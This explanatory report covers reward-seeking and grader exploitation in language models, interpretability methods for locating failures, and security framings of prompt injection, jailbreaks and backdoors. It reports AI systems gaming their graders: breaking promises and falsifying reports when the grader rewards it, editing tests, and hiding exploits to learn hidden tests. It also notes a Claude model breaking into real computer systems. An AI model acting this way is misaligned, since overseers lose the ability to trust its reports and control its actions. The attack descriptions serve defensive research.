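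Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement the data can support. In their model, the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. If developers collect M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is about 8.7 and the gain can't exceed 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to 4.7σ. If K is already above 8.7, allowing more optimisation doesn't raise the limit at all.

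Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The formula gives an upper bound on the gain, so it doesn't by itself predict that quality will fall as optimisation continues.

### Models that side with their grader

A language model might also learn to represent its grader and act on what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It's hard to detect because such a model behaves just as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they want. They therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader:

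1. They generated thousands of fictional documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. They compared how often the two copies showed the behaviour. A large difference in the grader's favour suggests reward-seeking.

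Contrasting two authorities matters because a model that hears only about the grader's preference might assume that users want the same thing.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Some tests involved harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader, while results for conflicts between the other authorities changed little.

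Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty at an early and a late stage. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended much more on the grader than the early model's did. The late model wasn't simply less honest, since it broke fewer promises than the early one when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

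Training that rewards cheating also had a strong effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The training raised the average difference in the grader's favour on a question of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, the model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training, since the model leaned more towards users than the original did.

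Siding with a grader is also different from finding its errors. In the promise test, the documents already described what the grader would reward, so the model did not have to discover this. Højmark and colleagues cite a more direct case from the evaluation organisation METR, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

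### Inside a single network

In all these cases, the grader is outside the network that exploits or agrees with it, so none of these studies shows one part of a trained network exploiting errors in another part.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its Claude models, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads activations detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, activations differed between tasks with more and less exploitable grading, and the difference grew during training. When researchers steered the activations away from the grader representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. An internal feature therefore helped the model earn reward, but it represented a grader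 outside the network.

Competition between components isn't enough to show exploitation. Attention heads that favour refusing and heads that favour continuing can push an answer in opposite directions without either group exploiting the other's errors. To show exploitation, researchers would need to find one component that proposes possible outputs and another that scores them, then show that the proposals favour outputs the scorer overrates and that correcting the scorer changes which output the network produces.

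There is some reason to expect this to be rare, because ordinary training adjusts all the weights to reduce the same loss. It therefore tends to correct a component that misleads another in a way that raises the loss. This protection is weaker when different parts have different training targets. For example, some networks both propose actions and predict their value. If training adjusts the proposals to raise the predicted value, it may favour actions that the network overvalues, so these networks would be a good place to look for internal exploitation.

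## Tracing a failure to particular neurons, channels and attention heads

Removing a suspected component is a good way to test whether it causes a failure if the component acts alone. But if several components produce the wrong output together, removing any one of them may change nothing, and different methods can give the same component very different scores.

Researchers developed these methods mostly between 2020 and 2024, in experiments on image classifiers or GPT-2 Small, a language model with only 117 million parameters. Researchers still use the methods on larger models, as Chowdhury and colleagues did in 2026 to study role-play jailbreaks.

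### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its usual output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but if a channel normally outputs values around 5, a zero gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and the model's answer may change for that reason alone. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that "ablation is not removal". To keep the activations closer to normal, some researchers instead use the component's average output, or its output on another input from the same dataset.

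Activation patching compares two related inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one on which it fails:

1. Run the network on both inputs and save the output of every component.
2. Run it again on one of the inputs, but give one component the output it had on the other.
3. Check whether the answer changes, then repeat with the next component.

If putting a component's correct output into the failing run repairs the answer, the failure depended on that component. If putting its corrupted output into the correct run breaks the answer, corrupting that component is enough to cause the failure. The two tests can give different results, as they did for the heads that Chowdhury and colleagues linked to role-play scenarios.

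### Head 10.10 and the letter Q

At the end, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a fixed direction for each possible next token to get that token's score, or logit. Because the stream is a sum of the components' outputs, each score is nearly a sum of their contributions. (A rescaling step just before the end makes this approximate.) Direct logit attribution calculates how much a head with output h favours the right answer over a wrong one:

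(u_right − u_wrong) · h

Here u_right and u_wrong are the directions for the two tokens. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1), the direction for the letter A is (1, 0), and the direction for Q is (1, 3). The head adds 2 to the score for A and 5 to the score for Q. If A is correct, the head's attribution is 2 − 5 = −3. The method leaves out any effect the head has by changing the input to later components.

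*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses direct logit attribution to study the mistakes GPT-2 Small makes with acronyms. Given a prompt such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model has to predict the third letter, O.

They began with activation patching on ordinary prompts. They swapped the third word for another, copied the resulting activations into the original run one head at a time, and measured how far the correct letter's lead over the best wrong letter fell. Of the model's 144 heads, 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 had the most effect (8.11 is head 11 in layer 8, counting from zero). Further tests suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

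Next they used gradients to search for third words that the model gets wrong, and collected 1,000 failing prompts. Words starting with A were about six times as common among the failures as in the original data, and words starting with S about three times as common. On the failing prompts with A, all three heads pushed the model away from the right letter, head 10.10 by far the most. They calculated this head's contribution to every capital letter and found that it consistently favoured Q. The failing prompts with S showed the same pattern.

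These calculations show which head contributed most to the wrong score, but not whether replacing its output would correct the answer. Removing head 10.10 would be a poor fix because the model also uses it to get ordinary acronyms right. The head may also be passing on an error from an earlier layer. The search replaced a whole word, which can change the right answer too, so the model's failures on these prompts are ordinary mistakes rather than responses to adversarial examples in the strict sense.

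### Corrupting a few channels

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran image classifiers on unaltered images but patched some first-layer channels with their activations from the attacked versions of those images. They used only images that the network had originally classified correctly.

In a CIFAR-10 network with 16 channels in its first layer, corrupting a single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Corrupting the worst combination of three lowered it by 98 points, although most combinations of three had little effect. If the effects of single channels added up, corrupting three would lower accuracy by at most 57 points, so the effects evidently reinforce one another. In a larger network with 32 channels in its first layer, some combinations of four lowered accuracy by more than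 50 points.

These results came from Auto-PGD, a gradient-based attack, with changes to the input limited to 8/255. Two other attacks caused comparable damage to the CIFAR-10 network only when Coppola and Lee corrupted almost all the channels. This may be because those attacks are designed to find the smallest change that works, which leaves less corruption in each channel. The same combinations of channels had the largest effects on the network's scores under all three attacks. Channels with larger weights tended to be more vulnerable, as one would expect if they amplify changes to the input.

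The experiment shows that corrupting three channels can be enough to make the network fail. Protecting those three might not make the network robust, because the attack also corrupts the other 13.

### Five heads and one wrong output

Scores can differ when components act together. In an invented example, five heads each add 1 unit towards a wrong output, and the model gives that output whenever the total is 3 or more. The total is 5, so the model fails.

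Removing any one head leaves 4 units, and the model still fails. Single ablation therefore gives every head a score of 0, as if none of them contributed to the failure.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for such cases. They consider an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of the others had voted differently, each remaining vote would have been decisive. They define the degree of responsibility as

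1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the vote or component in question. Each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the model, k is 2. With two other heads removed, 3 units remain and the model still fails, but removing this head as well leaves only 2 and the failure stops. Each head's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/3. (This measures causal responsibility, while blame also depends on what someone could have known.)

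The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the outcome into shares. Suppose that a researcher removes all five heads and then puts them back in random order. The failure returns with the third head, so that head gets the credit. Any given head comes third in one fifth of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/5. The general formula is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

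where n is the number of components and the sum covers every group S of components other than i. V is 1 if the model fails when only that group is present, and 0 if it doesn't. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of the same size as S. Adding a head changes the outcome only when two others are already present. There are six such pairs, each contributing 1/6, so the sum is 1, and dividing it by five gives 1/5.

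If the researcher treats all five heads as one component, removing it takes away all 5 units and stops the failure. This component scores 1 on all three measures.

All these scores are correct, but they have different uses. The 0 means removing one head won't repair the model. The 1/3 means the smallest repair involving this head removes three heads. The 1/5 is a share of the outcome, and the five shares add up to 1. The table shows how each head's scores change if the model needs fewer or more units to fail.

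| Units needed for failure | Single ablation | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |

The Shapley value never changes, because five identical heads always get equal shares. A researcher therefore can't use it to determine whether removing one head would be enough. Single ablation gives 0 in the original example partly because it measures only whether the model fails. If the researcher measured the total instead, removing a head would lower it from 5 to 4, which matches the 1 unit that direct logit attribution would give each head.

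### Shapley values in an image classifier

Calculating exact Shapley values for a real network requires testing every possible group of components. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated them for the 17,216 channels of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They removed channels one by one in random orders, replacing each channel's output with its average, and recorded how much each removal changed the result. To save time, they stopped each run once the network was too damaged to work, and kept sampling only the channels whose place among the 100 most important was still uncertain.

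Ordinary accuracy depended heavily on a few channels. Removing the top 10 reduced it from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels made no difference.

To find the channels that attacks rely on, Ghorbani and Zou replaced accuracy in the calculation with the attack's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and tried to make the network choose a randomly selected wrong class. Removing the 16 channels with the highest scores cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 74% to 67%. With channels chosen by neuron conductance, an older method based on gradients, the same reduction required removing 20 channels, and accuracy fell to 53.2%.

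However, Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed for the repaired network still works. They had found the channels that one set of attacks depended on, and the network had other weaknesses. The repair also reduced the success rate of attacks built on other architectures by 37% on average. An attack on the original network counted as successful only if it produced the chosen class, so the 0.1% figure doesn't mean that the repaired network classified nearly all the attacked images correctly.

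### Editing out a weakness

Shah and colleagues estimated how components work together by ablating many at once. For each image, they set a random 5% of the 22,720 channels in a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier to zero, recorded the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then fitted a linear regression:

lead ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Each m is 1 if a channel is working and 0 if it is ablated, b is a constant, and each w is the estimated contribution of one channel. The regression's predictions for new combinations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one channel at a time. The regression still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

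To remove a weakness, Shah and colleagues compared each component's contribution on images that showed the weakness with its contribution on other images. They ablated the components that contributed most to errors on the first set. One test used a backdoor, a weakness that someone deliberately plants in the training data. They added a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 of the network's 2,306 channels, chosen using only ten pairs of images, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84%. Accuracy on images without the square changed by at most one percentage point.

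They also edited a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Misleading words in a picture can fool the model. Writing "taxi" on a household object, for example, can make it classify the object as a taxi. Ablating selected components raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on images with digitally added words, and from 54% to 86% on photographs in which the words were physically present.

A successful repair doesn't always identify the cause of a failure. Shah and colleagues could also correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, by ablating a few channels chosen for that image. The median loss of overall accuracy was at most 0.2%. If a few well-chosen ablations can correct almost any single error, the correction is weak evidence that the channels were faulty. They may have been working normally even though they supported the wrong class. The backdoor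 result is stronger evidence, because ablating the same 25 channels corrected many images that the researchers hadn't used to choose them.

### Components that take over after ablation

In the five-head example, removing one head does not change what the others do. In a real network, an ablation changes the input to later layers, so other components may behave differently and make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues described this in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

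Suppose that a main head adds 3 units towards a wrong output, and a later backup head adds 3 units only if the main head is missing. Removing the main head doesn't change the output because the backup adds the same 3 units, so single ablation attributes no effect to the head that produced the failure. Shapley values attribute half of the effect to each head, although the backup contributed nothing to the original failure.

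A researcher can get around this by removing the main head while holding the backup's output at its original value of 0, which stops the failure. But this puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself, and Chockler and Halpern's work shows that a cause's degree of responsibility can depend on whether such states are allowed. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, but 1/2 if we can't, because his throw was accurate and would have hit an unbroken bottle.

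Holding the backup head fixed shows what the main head contributed to the original failure. But the researcher has to let the backup head respond to find out whether removing the main head would repair the model.

### Circuits that fail on unusual inputs

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that performs a task. They test it by ablating everything else and checking whether the output stays the same on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also examines the worst cases for three published circuits.

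Two of the circuits were in GPT-2 Small. One completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, by naming the recipient. The other completes the year in which an event ended so that it is later than the year the event began. The third circuit, in a small four-layer model, names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, the researchers ran the circuit on 1,000 inputs and took the activations outside it from 1,000 others. They used KL divergence, which is 0 if two outputs are identical, to compare the circuit's output with the full model's.

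| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The names circuit did worst on sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Components outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts, so a test based on averages could easily miss them. The years circuit was more reliable, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

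This test was harder than the ones researchers originally used to find the circuits. For instance, the replacement sentences could differ in object and place as well as names, which may explain part of the divergence. But the worst cases came from random sampling, and the names task included only eight objects, so a deliberate search would probably find worse cases. This matters for robustness because attackers look for unusual inputs, on which components outside the known circuit may determine the answer.

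A method can also produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite reports that several common methods, including some causal ones, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. One simple test of a claim about particular channels is to compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen channels, as Ghorbani and Zou did when they measured accuracy.

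### Choosing the components

Every score also depends on how the researcher divides up the network. Shah and colleagues point out that the components of a transformer could be whole attention blocks, single heads or individual weights. In the five-head example, a researcher might group three of the heads into one block and the other two into another. Only the larger block can produce the failure alone, so single ablation, degree of responsibility and Shapley value all give it 1 and give the smaller block 0, although the five heads are identical.

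Researchers disagree about which units to use. Many have used sparse autoencoders to look for internal features because single neurons seemed to combine unrelated properties. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are the right units. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are rarely active, have short descriptions and behave predictably. If this is true of large networks in general, interference may contribute less to their fragility than experiments on toy models suggest. But a failure may still depend on thousands of neurons, even if each one has a clear description.

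Studying single neurons has already helped to find some hidden weaknesses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in open models before and after further training, which helped an auditor discover behaviours that the training had hidden in the models. They also studied methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the underlying weakness has gone, as was also true of the repaired image classifier that a new attack could still fool.

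A complete account of how a model's components work together would make it easier to check claims about what causes a failure, but it has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from this goal towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers still look for the root causes of specific incidents, such as Claude breaking into real computer systems. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context influenced its decision, so a useful explanation may not need to identify a neuron or head.

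## How internal weaknesses fit the concepts of computer security

Computer security has standard terms for how a hidden weakness leads to a visible failure. They work well for questions about the system around a neural network, such as what an email assistant can do and whose orders it should follow, but less well inside the network, where nobody has fully specified the correct behaviour and a weakness may have no single location to repair.

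### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can stay dormant until some input activates it.

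A vulnerability is an internal fault that allows an external fault to harm the system. An attack is a malicious external fault, and an exploit is a ready-made way to carry one out, such as a script. The table applies these terms to four failures, using the most likely explanation of each.

| Failure | Vulnerability | Attack | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier labels a dog as a truck | It relies on a fragile pattern | Slight changes to the pixels | Internal features for trucks become active |
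| A model answers a harmful request | Its harm signal has too little influence on refusal | A role-play prompt | The harm signal fades before the answer begins |
| An assistant forwards private email | It judges who wrote a text by its style | A hidden line in an email | It treats the line as the user's instruction |
| A classifier labels a cat as an aeroplane | Someone taught it to link a blue square with aeroplanes | A blue square on the picture | Internal features for aeroplanes become active |

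An error doesn't always become a failure. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, role-play weakened the harm signal at the start of the answer even when the model refused. A model can therefore pass a test while being close to failing it.

The failure of one component can also act as a fault in the next. If a model wrongly decides to forward some messages, the model has failed, but the email system has not failed until it sends them. Software that asks the user for confirmation before sending can still prevent the second failure.

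"Error" is the hardest term to apply, because nobody knows what a network's correct activations are. An engineer can check whether a bank balance in a computer's memory is right, but researchers usually call an activation wrong only because it differs from the activation on a similar input that the network handled correctly.

It can also be hard to say whether a fault is accidental. Avižienis and colleagues class a typical software bug as a mistake, but also recognise deliberate faults without malice, which result from trade-offs over performance or cost. A developer who skips adversarial training to save money, knowing the classifier will be fragile, has arguably introduced such a fault.

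### Attack surface and threat model

A system's attack surface is every place where an attacker could influence it. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four capabilities that attackers of generative AI may have. They may control some of the training data, send queries to the model, change documents that it will read, or alter its weights.

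The same weakness can be serious under one threat model and irrelevant under another. Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can remove its refusal direction, but a user of an online chatbot can't do so directly. For images, the perturbation budget is an unusually exact threat model, although a real attacker may not stay within it.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection closely resembles a problem that Hardy (1988) described in *The Confused Deputy*. In his "nearly true story", a company that sold computer time had a compiler that let users choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user gave the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the records.

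The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used one party's permission to do what the other asked. Similarly, an assistant that follows instructions in a planted email uses its permission to send messages from the user's account on behalf of someone who has no such permission.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Likewise, a model that follows planted text may do little harm if it can only write summaries, but it becomes a serious vulnerability when a developer lets it send email.

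The source of the confusion is different in a language model. Hardy's compiler handled the user's file name and its own separately, but couldn't specify to the operating system which permission to use for each. A language model may fail to identify the source of an instruction because of role confusion. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, describe the ambiguity as being about the user's intent. An agent can't reliably distinguish a request to open a web page from instructions on that page.

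Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging information using only a capability that the user had supplied. An email assistant could similarly receive a capability to read the inbox but none to send messages. If the user wanted to forward an invoice to an accountant, the software could add permission to send to that one address. The model might still choose the wrong message, because capabilities limit the harm a confused deputy can do but don't prevent the confusion.

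### Mixing instructions with data

Prompt injection also resembles SQL injection, which is named after the language used for database commands. If a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a command, an attacker can enter text that the database will treat as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the surname separate from the command so that the database never executes what the user typed.

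Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection and SQL injection similar because applications give a language model its data and instructions through the same channel. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025) argues that the comparison is dangerous. A database processes commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no such boundary to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

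The argument is right about enforcement, but models do learn a partial distinction between instructions and data. ASIDE, the design that rotates the embeddings of data, made attacks succeed less often. Even there, trusted software supplied the mark, but the model had to learn to respect it. A parameterised query works whatever the attacker types, whereas training only makes success less likely. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

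1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He fears that developers will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became rare on websites only after about a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

### Single points of failure and common-mode failures

A single point of failure is a component whose loss is enough to make the whole system fail. The refusal direction is one, because removing it stops a model from refusing. Other directions also control refusal, but if removing any one of them is enough to stop it, they aren't backups, because the model needs all of them to refuse. If refusing took three steps, and each step independently survived 95% of attacks, the model would refuse in only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of attacks.

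Whether refusal is a single point of failure for a whole product depends on what surrounds the model. A separate filter that checks the model's answers can serve as a backup, as long as it doesn't fail on the same inputs.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when similar errors cause several components to fail together. Suppose three models check each input, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if an attack that fools the first model has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of the others, 2.5% get through, 25 times as many. This kind of failure is likely in neural networks because attacks that fool one network can transfer to others. Networks trained on the same data can learn the same fragile patterns and arrange their internal features in similar ways.

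Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies protect a system against random hardware breakdowns but not against a reproducible design flaw, which every copy shares. Engineers usually address such flaws through design diversity, building separate versions that do the same job. Li, Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between neural networks trained with different objectives, so varying the training objective may protect a system better than varying the architecture.

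According to Vassilev and colleagues, suffixes that attackers optimise on open models can also work on closed ones. Because many applications use the same underlying model, one weakness can affect products from many companies.

### Models as insider risks

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. He wasn't claiming that models are malicious.

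Companies already manage powerful employees by checking their identity, limiting their privileges and recording what they do. Nadella wants similar controls outside the model, including a way for an authorised person to stop it in the middle of a task. He also argues that no model should check its own work and that no important outcome should depend on one model alone.

These controls don't depend on knowing why a model fails, so they can limit the damage whether the cause is interference between features, role confusion or something nobody has discovered. But a model differs from an employee in ways that matter for security. The prospect of dismissal may deter an employee, while a planted instruction can redirect a model that has no lasting motive to cause harm. Unlike employees, copies of a model all have the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many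 others.

Nadella also wrote that companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its weights or training data the way they can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to specific code. Researchers have traced some failures to particular channels or attention heads, but these methods are too incomplete for a company to base its security on.

### Backdoors and the supply chain

A backdoor is a weakness planted to make a system misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. Avižienis and colleagues include such "trapdoors" among malicious development faults. In a neural network, a backdoor can arise in much the same way as an accidental weakness. The blue square that Shah and colleagues added to aeroplane pictures predicted the label, and nothing in training distinguished it from a fragile pattern in the original photographs. Unlike such a pattern, the square was put there by someone who knew how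 to use it.

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on something that developers obtain from others. Vassilev and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a domain on the list and replace its content.
- An attacker can publish a ready-trained model with a backdoor, which may survive both fine-tuning and further safety training.
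- A model can appear harmless at full numerical precision but become harmful when someone compresses it to run on cheaper hardware.

This security concept fits neural networks well, but the usual defences are less effective. A publisher can release a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so developers can check that a file hasn't changed, but the hash can't show that the original was safe. Developers can inspect open-source code for a backdoor, but they may not be able to find one in a model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite a method for planting undetectable backdoors, although nobody has yet shown that it is practical.

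### What official schemes count as a vulnerability

NIST's taxonomy covers all these attacks, but it sorts them by the attacker's aims and abilities, the type of system and the stage of its life cycle, not by internal cause. An adversarial image counts as an "evasion" attack whether it exploits a fragile pattern in the data or interference between features. The taxonomy also leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

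Security traditionally protects three properties of a system: confidentiality, integrity (no improper changes) and availability. A jailbreak may violate none of them, because a user who obtains forbidden instructions hasn't necessarily stolen data, altered anything or interrupted the service. NIST therefore adds a fourth kind of attack for generative AI, in which the attacker aims to enable misuse.

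Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main catalogue of software vulnerabilities, hasn't made a similar change. According to NVIDIA, CVE policy gives an identifying number only to a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA, which has an interest as a publisher of models, argues that an individual model is usually the wrong thing to list because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses it.

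The catalogue's AI working group has taken a similar position. It told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, and it drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the group initially thought an injection could get a number if it exposed personal data, but generally shouldn't if it only evaded detection.

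This approach makes sense for Hardy's reason, since a model's weakness may become dangerous only when an application gives the model certain permissions. However, a weakness that many applications share can end up with no number of its own. A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of weakness instead of individual cases. MITRE (2024), which maintains the catalogue, added an entry covering prompt injection and was still revising it in April 2026.

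Some companies accept reports about a model's behaviour whether or not the behaviour qualifies for a CVE number. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered rewards to people who find ways around their safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute said that such programmes could be useful. The two bodies also suggested principles for running them, based partly on the institute's work judging a Gray Swan attack competition, as Professional Security reported.

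In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

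Real attacks can exploit weaknesses in both the software and the model. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software flaws with the hijacking of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The attack worked about half the time and, under certain conditions, could give an attacker remote control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

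### Specifications, patches and accuracy

A vulnerability is easier to identify when someone has specified what the system should do. No document specifies every image that counts as a dog, so researchers rely on people's judgement. People disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse. Prompt injection comes closer to breaking a clear rule, because an assistant shouldn't take orders from strangers' emails, but even that rule has exceptions, such as when a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a particular email.

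Definitions from dependability engineering partly allow for this. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can meet its specification and still fail its users, which shows that the specification was faulty. They accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Such disputes are much more common for neural networks.

Repairs are a bigger problem. A common software flaw is an unchecked buffer, where a program accepts more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. An engineer can find the relevant code and add a check. A network's weakness may be spread across many weights, and changing them may only replace one weakness with another. For example, a new attack could still fool Ghorbani and Zou's repaired image classifier.

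Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that makes a complete repair look even harder. If a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, so making the behaviour rarer doesn't remove the vulnerability. But such prompts may be very hard to find, and they still recommend testing because it can make an attack require more resources than many attackers have.

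Fixing an unchecked buffer doesn't usually make a program worse at its main task, but making a network more robust often lowers its accuracy, partly because fragile patterns can help classify ordinary images.

Vassilev and colleagues describe this trade-off with a Pareto front, the set of best possible combinations of accuracy and robustness. Only models on the front have to get worse in one to improve in the other, and current models may well be below it. For example, the training that Chua and colleagues used reduced both successful jailbreaks and needless refusals.

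### Limiting the privileges of an untrusted component

Security engineers can make a system safer by reducing how much it depends on a component, without repairing the component itself. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. In their account, one system trusts another to the extent that it has no way to tolerate the other's failures. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly recommend treating models as untrusted components.

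David C recommends safeguards that follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. He cites a proposal to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what that stranger was allowed to do, which wouldn't include forwarding the user's messages.

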